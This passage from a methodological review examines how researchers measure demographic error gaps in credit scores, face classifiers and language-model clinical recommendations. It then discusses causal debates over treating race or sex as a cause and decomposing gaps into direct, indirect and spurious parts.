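In the model, noise accounts for much of the problem for minority applicants. If their scores were as precise as other applicants', about half of the approval gap would close, and lenders would wrongly reject 6.0% of minority applicants instead of 9.7%. Low-income applicants' scores are only slightly noisier than other applicants', but their true risks vary less than half as much. More precise scores would therefore barely change their approval rate, even though their AUROC was the lowest of all. According to the study's abstract, equal precision would roughly halve disparities for disadvantaged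 groups, but for approvals this is true only of minority applicants.

### Newer evidence

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a conventional score with a machine learning model, using records from another credit bureau. Their model raised the overall AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.91, with the largest gains for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy present this as contradicting Blattner and Nelson.

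The two sets of results are closer than that suggests. In Blattner and Nelson's table, boosted trees also improved on VantageScore more for minority applicants (by 0.066) than for others (by 0.058). The better model helped both groups and narrowed the gap slightly, but most of it remained. Albanesi and Vamossy may be right that better models would help these borrowers, and Blattner and Nelson may also be right that the credit files limit how far the gap can close.

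*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people, most of whom had reported their own race. It doesn't compare AUROCs, but its results are relevant to both parts of the explanation.

They found little sign that Black Americans lack credit files. At age 30, 94% of Black people had one, compared with 91% of everyone, and Black people averaged 10 accounts while White people averaged 11. Past defaults differed far more. At that age, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had been at least 90 days late on a bill or loan in the previous four years. This fits the table of file types, where the largest difference in thin files was in those with a severe default.

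Bakker and colleagues also found that the same score corresponded to different risks for Black and White borrowers. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind within four years. Noise alone could produce this difference, because 650 is above the median for Black people and below it for White people, and the true risk of people with a noisy score tends to be closer to their own group's average. Blattner and Nelson showed the same effect in simulations. Bakker and colleagues got similar results using their own predictions instead of the score, and they too attribute the pattern to the information in the files, not the scoring method.

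How researchers record race affects these results. An earlier study by the company behind VantageScore inferred race from ZIP codes and found no such difference in risk. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that finding and traced it mainly to the ZIP codes, which misclassified many people's race. Albanesi and Vamossy inferred race from census data, and Blattner and Nelson inferred it from names and addresses, so both studies may have understated the gaps.

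The 2026 results give less support to the idea that unsteady incomes explain the gap. Detailed five-year income histories accounted for at most 19% of the difference in late payments between Black and White people. The difference was almost as large among people whose income never changed by more than 10% from one year to the next. But these are annual figures, so they can't show whether someone missed a payment after a few weeks without work.

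## Face images and patient descriptions in which only the attribute changes

The credit researchers had to use borrowers' files as they were, but with a face image or a written patient case, an experimenter can set the attribute and leave the rest of the input alone. This is like changing the values in one column of a table of patient records, except that a face conveys race and sex in many ways at once, so the experimenter has to decide exactly what to change.

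### Skin tone in photographs of politicians

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women and fewer than 1% of light-skinned men.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) collected 1,204 similar photographs and tested IBM's Watson gender classifier on them to find out whether skin tone itself caused the accuracy gap. The classifier was right for 82.5% of dark-skinned women, 98.5% of light-skinned women and over 99% of men.

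The team then changed only the brightness of the skin in the photographs, because light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness and very little in hue. One method shifted the brightness of every skin pixel by the same amount. The other, optimal transport, gave the skin the full range of brightness found in another person's photograph while changing the image as little as possible, and its results looked more natural.

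| | Dark-skinned women, lightened | Light-skinned women, darkened |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 212 | 296 |
| Score moved by 0.1 or less, simple shift | 86.6% | 96.3% |
| Score moved by 0.1 or less, optimal transport | 76.6% | 92.1% |
| Mistakes corrected by lightening (shift, transport) | 5, 9 | |
| Mistakes created by darkening (shift, transport) | | 0, 2 |

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. Lightening the skin corrected Watson's classification of only nine of 212 women, but Watson had misclassified only about 37 of them. If lightening created no new mistakes, it closed about a quarter of the 16-point gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. The workshop version, *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019), is more cautious, offering "initial evidence" that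 skin type alone does not drive the gap.

Hair length was the next possible explanation. Watson recognized 75% of dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% for light-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women (72%, against 46% of the light-skinned women). If the dark-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, Watson's accuracy on them would rise by about 4 points, again roughly a quarter of the gap.

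The team could not change hairstyles convincingly, so they trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. Gaps of 14 to 20 points between dark-skinned and light-skinned women remained. Like other omission tests, this one shows that a gap can arise without the omitted feature, but Watson may still have relied on hair.

The researchers also searched each image for the smallest part that would get the same classification by itself. For women, this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks. The classifier had learned from photographs of celebrities, many of them white women wearing makeup, so the researchers suspect that differences in facial structure explain the gap in errors. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying facial structure.

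### Generated faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, avoided the problem of editing hair by generating faces. Their generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic image of a person who doesn't exist. They generated 5,000 faces, had people rate each one for gender, skin tone, hair length, age and other attributes, and fitted a linear model for each attribute. Each model gives a direction $n_j$, and moving the numbers in that direction increases attribute $j$.

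These directions overlap. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The team therefore moved along adjusted directions $v_j$ that leave the predicted values of the other attributes alone:

$$v_j \cdot n_k = 0 \quad \text{for every } k \neq j$$

Suppose a face is described by only two numbers, where gender depends on the first and hair length increases with their sum. Increasing only the second number lengthens the hair without changing the gender, whereas increasing both changes the gender too.

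The team made 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female. Five people rated every image on each attribute, and the team treated these ratings as the true labels because the generator sometimes produced faces without the intended attributes. After removing children, unrealistic images and faces that were hard to categorize, the team had 5,335 images.

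Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers on public face collections. On a copy of the parliament photographs, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, changing the skin tone made no consistent difference. Both classifiers made more mistakes on women than on men, especially on women with short hair. In a regression of the errors on all the rated attributes, gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age had effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible. The researchers concluded that the apparent effect of skin color in the observational audit was probably an effect of hair length, because the two are correlated in the parliament photographs.

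The Watson results support only part of this explanation. Watson was 15 points less accurate for dark-skinned women among women with short hair, and 7.5 points less accurate among those with long hair. Watson is a different classifier, but these gaps suggest that hair did not fully explain the gap in the parliament photographs.

The generated faces also differed in ways the team had not intended. When they lengthened a man's hair, the generator often added a beard. When they turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, a feature nobody had rated. Earrings could help a classifier recognize a dark-skinned woman and hide a real effect of skin tone. Removing ambiguous faces could also hide that effect if people found more of the dark-skinned women hard to categorize.

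Hairstyle also matters in face recognition, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2023) balanced test photographs of men and women on how much of the face their hair covered. The gender gap then largely disappeared for two systems, both in a set of photographs of white people and in a set of African Americans. Generated faces are harder to use for testing face recognition because an invented person has no real identity to check a match against. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) dealt with this by having people judge whether the faces in 48,000 generated pairs looked like the same person.

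### Changed recommendations in patient cases

Patient descriptions are much easier to edit than face images. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a very large experiment using edited descriptions in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's announcement, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine large language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, adds that the models more often directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often.

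These are output gaps. If race is medically irrelevant to a case, two different recommendations can't both be best, but the comparison doesn't show which is worse. Sending more Black patients to urgent care could mean the models overtreat them or undertreat everyone else. Half of the cases were synthetic, so they have no patient outcomes to check the recommendations against.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, changed the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases from the Boston hospital whose admissions Licoppe and colleagues studied. Five models rated the urgency of each version on the standard five-level scale. The two versions got different ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

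That percentage gives little indication of which sex fares worse. The table compares two of the models, and its last three rows are calculated from the published ratios.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different ratings | 11.7% | 43.8% |
| Woman rated less urgent, for each man rated less urgent | 1.34 | 0.92 |
| Woman rated less urgent | 6.7% | 21.0% |
| Man rated less urgent | 5.0% | 22.8% |
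| Net disadvantage | women, 1.7 points | men, 1.8 points |

Nemotron's ratings changed almost four times as often as Gemini's, but the changes mostly canceled out. Some changes are due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Gemini did so in 0.4% of cases.

DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the clearest difference in one direction, rating the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Yet its ratings corresponded to almost the same hospital admission rates for women and men, with a calibration gap of 0.013. A model can therefore treat the two versions of a case differently without a matching calibration gap among real patients. Men's and women's records differ in other ways, which may offset the effect of the label. Admission is also an imperfect measure of need, as in Licoppe and colleagues' study.

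Adding any description of the patient can change an answer, whichever group it names. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a race and sex in front of 150 medical exam questions, and 20.3% of six models' answers differed from those they gave without it. The added phrase also made the patient 45 years old unless the question opened with an age, even when the case was about a newborn, so some of the patients were impossible, as can happen when the attribute is flipped in tabular data. *Beyond Accuracy* calls the experiment a stress test and not a clean causal intervention.

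In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 audit with dental X-rays, Claude changed its diagnosis for 12.0% of the patients described as White and 15.5% of those described as Hispanic. The difference between racial groups was not significant, and Claude and the other two models each changed their diagnoses at similar rates for men and women. Most of Claude's changes had little to do with which race the description named, so counting them all would overstate its sensitivity to race.

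### Cases with a known diagnosis

To measure an error gap, the experimenter must know the right answers and count the mistakes under each label. Exam questions have right answers, but the 20.3% figure includes every changed answer, not just changes from right to wrong. If 10 answers out of 100 go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, a fifth of the answers have changed but the error rate is the same.

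Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) counted mistakes in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They took 286 published radiology cases with known diagnoses and made eight versions of each, with a different combination of patient race and sex in each version. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version from the written findings and, separately, from the images, with three runs under each of three prompts. Radiologists checked the 123,552 answers.

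The study found about as many statistically significant differences in accuracy as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. It did not correct for the number of comparisons, and it concludes from these differences that the models showed racial and sex bias.

| | Comparisons | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between races | 216 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Between sexes | 72 | 4 | 3.6 |

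So the results give no good evidence that the label causes an error gap. They also rule out a large gap, at least for GPT-5 when it was given written findings. Its accuracy then stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% for every label and prompt. With the basic prompt, the 95% interval ran from about 1 point less accurate for Black men than for White men to about 3 points more accurate. The tests with images are harder to interpret because the image stayed the same when the label changed, so an image that contains clues to race, as chest X-rays do, could contradict the label.

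The label may matter more when the evidence is unclear. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases, half clearly describing anorexia and half deliberately ambiguous. Ten language model versions diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases, whatever the patient's race or sex. In the ambiguous cases, the odds of a depression diagnosis were six times as high for Black patients as for White patients with the same symptoms, enough to turn a 20% chance into 60%.

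The clear cases have a right answer and show no error gap. The ambiguous cases show large gaps, but the team wrote them to allow more than one diagnosis, so these are differences in output rather than in error rates. Real patients often fall between the two, with a condition that is unclear at first and that a doctor confirms later. Testing models on unclear early records of patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed could show whether the shifts in ambiguous cases lead to errors. McCalla and colleagues add that their design can show that the label caused a change, but not why the model responded to it.

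### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some scholars would deny that any of these experiments measures an effect of race. Paul Holland, whose motto was "no causation without manipulation", argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that an effect is the difference between two outcomes for the same person, one with a treatment and one without. This makes sense only if the person could have been either treated or untreated. On his view, a student can do well on an exam because she studied, but not because she is a woman, since nobody could have assigned her the other sex.

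The usual objection to the rule that a cause must be something people can change is that the moon causes tides although nobody can move it. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, accept the rule and study the race or sex that a decision maker perceives, which an experimenter can change. For example, an employer can receive the same application with a different name on it. Everything fixed before the employer first perceives the applicant's race counts as background. The experiments with patient cases fit this account well, because the label reaches the model at a definite moment. But inequality that had already shaped the patient's record also counts as background.

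*Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of components, such as skin color, name, dialect and neighborhood, some of which an experimenter can vary separately. A study can also compare members of one group who differ in a single component, as Mojarad and Tang did with Black speakers' pronunciation. But the components may not act separately. When Young and Matthews changed only the stated gender, Gemini rated the woman less urgent as often as the man. The disadvantage for women appeared only when the name also changed.

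In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) ask what would happen if a variable other than race changed. The racial difference in health that remains after adjusting for income is the difference that would be left if Black people had the same incomes as White people, but only if the analyst has measured whatever affects both income and health. A gap in model errors that remains after matching has a similar interpretation. In the earlier example where a model missed more cases among uninsured patients, the gap left after matching on insurance is the one that would remain if both groups had the same coverage, provided that insurance itself affects the errors.

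*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), by Issa Kohler-Hausmann, rejects the idea of two people who are identical except for race. It argues that race consists partly of the meanings a society attaches to people's traits, and is not a feature added to an otherwise raceless person. The same address or manner of speaking can mean different things in a Black person and a White person, so an experimenter who changes only race does not hold the meaning of these traits fixed. On this view, identifying discrimination requires first saying what race is and which ways of treating people because of it are wrong.

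Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu extended the argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from sex to a person's choice of university department assumes that the two are separate and that one could change without the other. If such social facts are part of what sex is, the arrow is a mistake. Similarly, moving diagonally is what makes a chess piece a bishop, so the move is not an effect of being a bishop.

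The generated faces raise the same problem in practice, because changing only the gender of a face requires deciding whether earrings are part of looking like a woman. Balakrishnan and colleagues say the answer depends on the culture. They also treat short hair as a nuisance factor to remove from the comparison, but someone who counts hairstyle as part of race would say that this removes part of the effect.

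Naftali Weinberger (2022) replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* by defending experiments that vary the signals of race a decision maker receives, which can be done without changing anyone's race. This seems right for models. Whether DeepSeek's rating changes when "man" becomes "woman" is a fact about the software, whatever sex turns out to be. The objection counts more against methods that need a full causal diagram than against changing a word, but it does limit what we can conclude from a negative result. For example, Watson's output could depend on race even though it barely changes with skin brightness.

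### Dividing an error gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) proposed one such method, the three-part division mentioned in the section on surgical complications. The direct part of the gap comes from the model's use of A itself, the indirect part from features that A influences (W), and the spurious part from characteristics that are related to A but don't result from it (Z).

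Take only people who are actually sick. Let $m(a, a' \mid g)$ be the share of group g's sick members that the model would miss if it received the label a and their W took the values it would have had in group a′. The gap is then the sum of three steps:

$$\underbrace{m(1,0 \mid 0) - m(0,0 \mid 0)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{m(1,1 \mid 0) - m(1,0 \mid 0)}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{m(1,1 \mid 1) - m(1,1 \mid 0)}_{\text{spurious}}$$

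*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes the spurious part as the difference that would remain between two groups with the same true outcome if both had the same value of the attribute.

Suppose a model's miss rate for sick patients is 10%, plus 10 percentage points if they are uninsured, 20 if they live in a rural area, and 5 if they are labeled as group 1. Group membership affects whether people are insured but not where they live. In group 0, 20% are uninsured and 10% are rural. In group 1, 40% are uninsured and 30% are rural. Sickness is equally common across all these categories.

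| | Missed, group 0 | Missed, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and patients | 14% | 25% | 11 points |
| Everyone labeled group 0 | 14% | 20% | 6 points |
| Labels flipped | 19% | 20% | 1 point |
| Group 1 matched to group 0 on area | 14% | 21% | 7 points |
| Group 1 matched to group 0 on area and insurance | 14% | 19% | 5 points |

The direct part of the gap is 5 points, the indirect part 2 and the spurious part 4. Giving everyone the same label removes the direct part. Flipping the labels subtracts the direct part twice, because it changes both groups' predictions. Matching on area removes the spurious part, and matching on insurance as well removes the indirect part.

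Measuring the direct effect requires no causal diagram, because the analyst can change the label and run the model again, as the experiments with patient cases do. *Fair Enough?* (2023) gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where changing an applicant's gender but not the department measures only the direct effect. To include the indirect effect, the analyst must also let the choice of department change, which requires knowing how gender affects that choice.

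Separating the other two parts requires deciding which covariates belong in W and which in Z. If group membership did not affect insurance in the example, insurance would move to Z, and the split would change from 5, 2 and 4 points to 5, 0 and 6, even though the data and the model would be the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies here, because a feature that is part of race belongs in neither list.

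A gap can remain after matching even when the direct part is zero. For the weak-test group from the first section, flipping the group label changed no errors, so the direct part was zero, but matching on the test result left the whole gap. The gap came from the indirect and spurious parts, because sick people in that group tested positive less often. Matching everyone on the test result can't remove it, because it doesn't make the sick members of the two groups alike.

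*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) divides output gaps in the same way and lets an analyst declare some routes acceptable, for example because a business needs the information. If several variables share an unobserved cause, the size of each part may not be uniquely determined, even when everyone agrees on the diagram. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) estimates a range of values in such cases.
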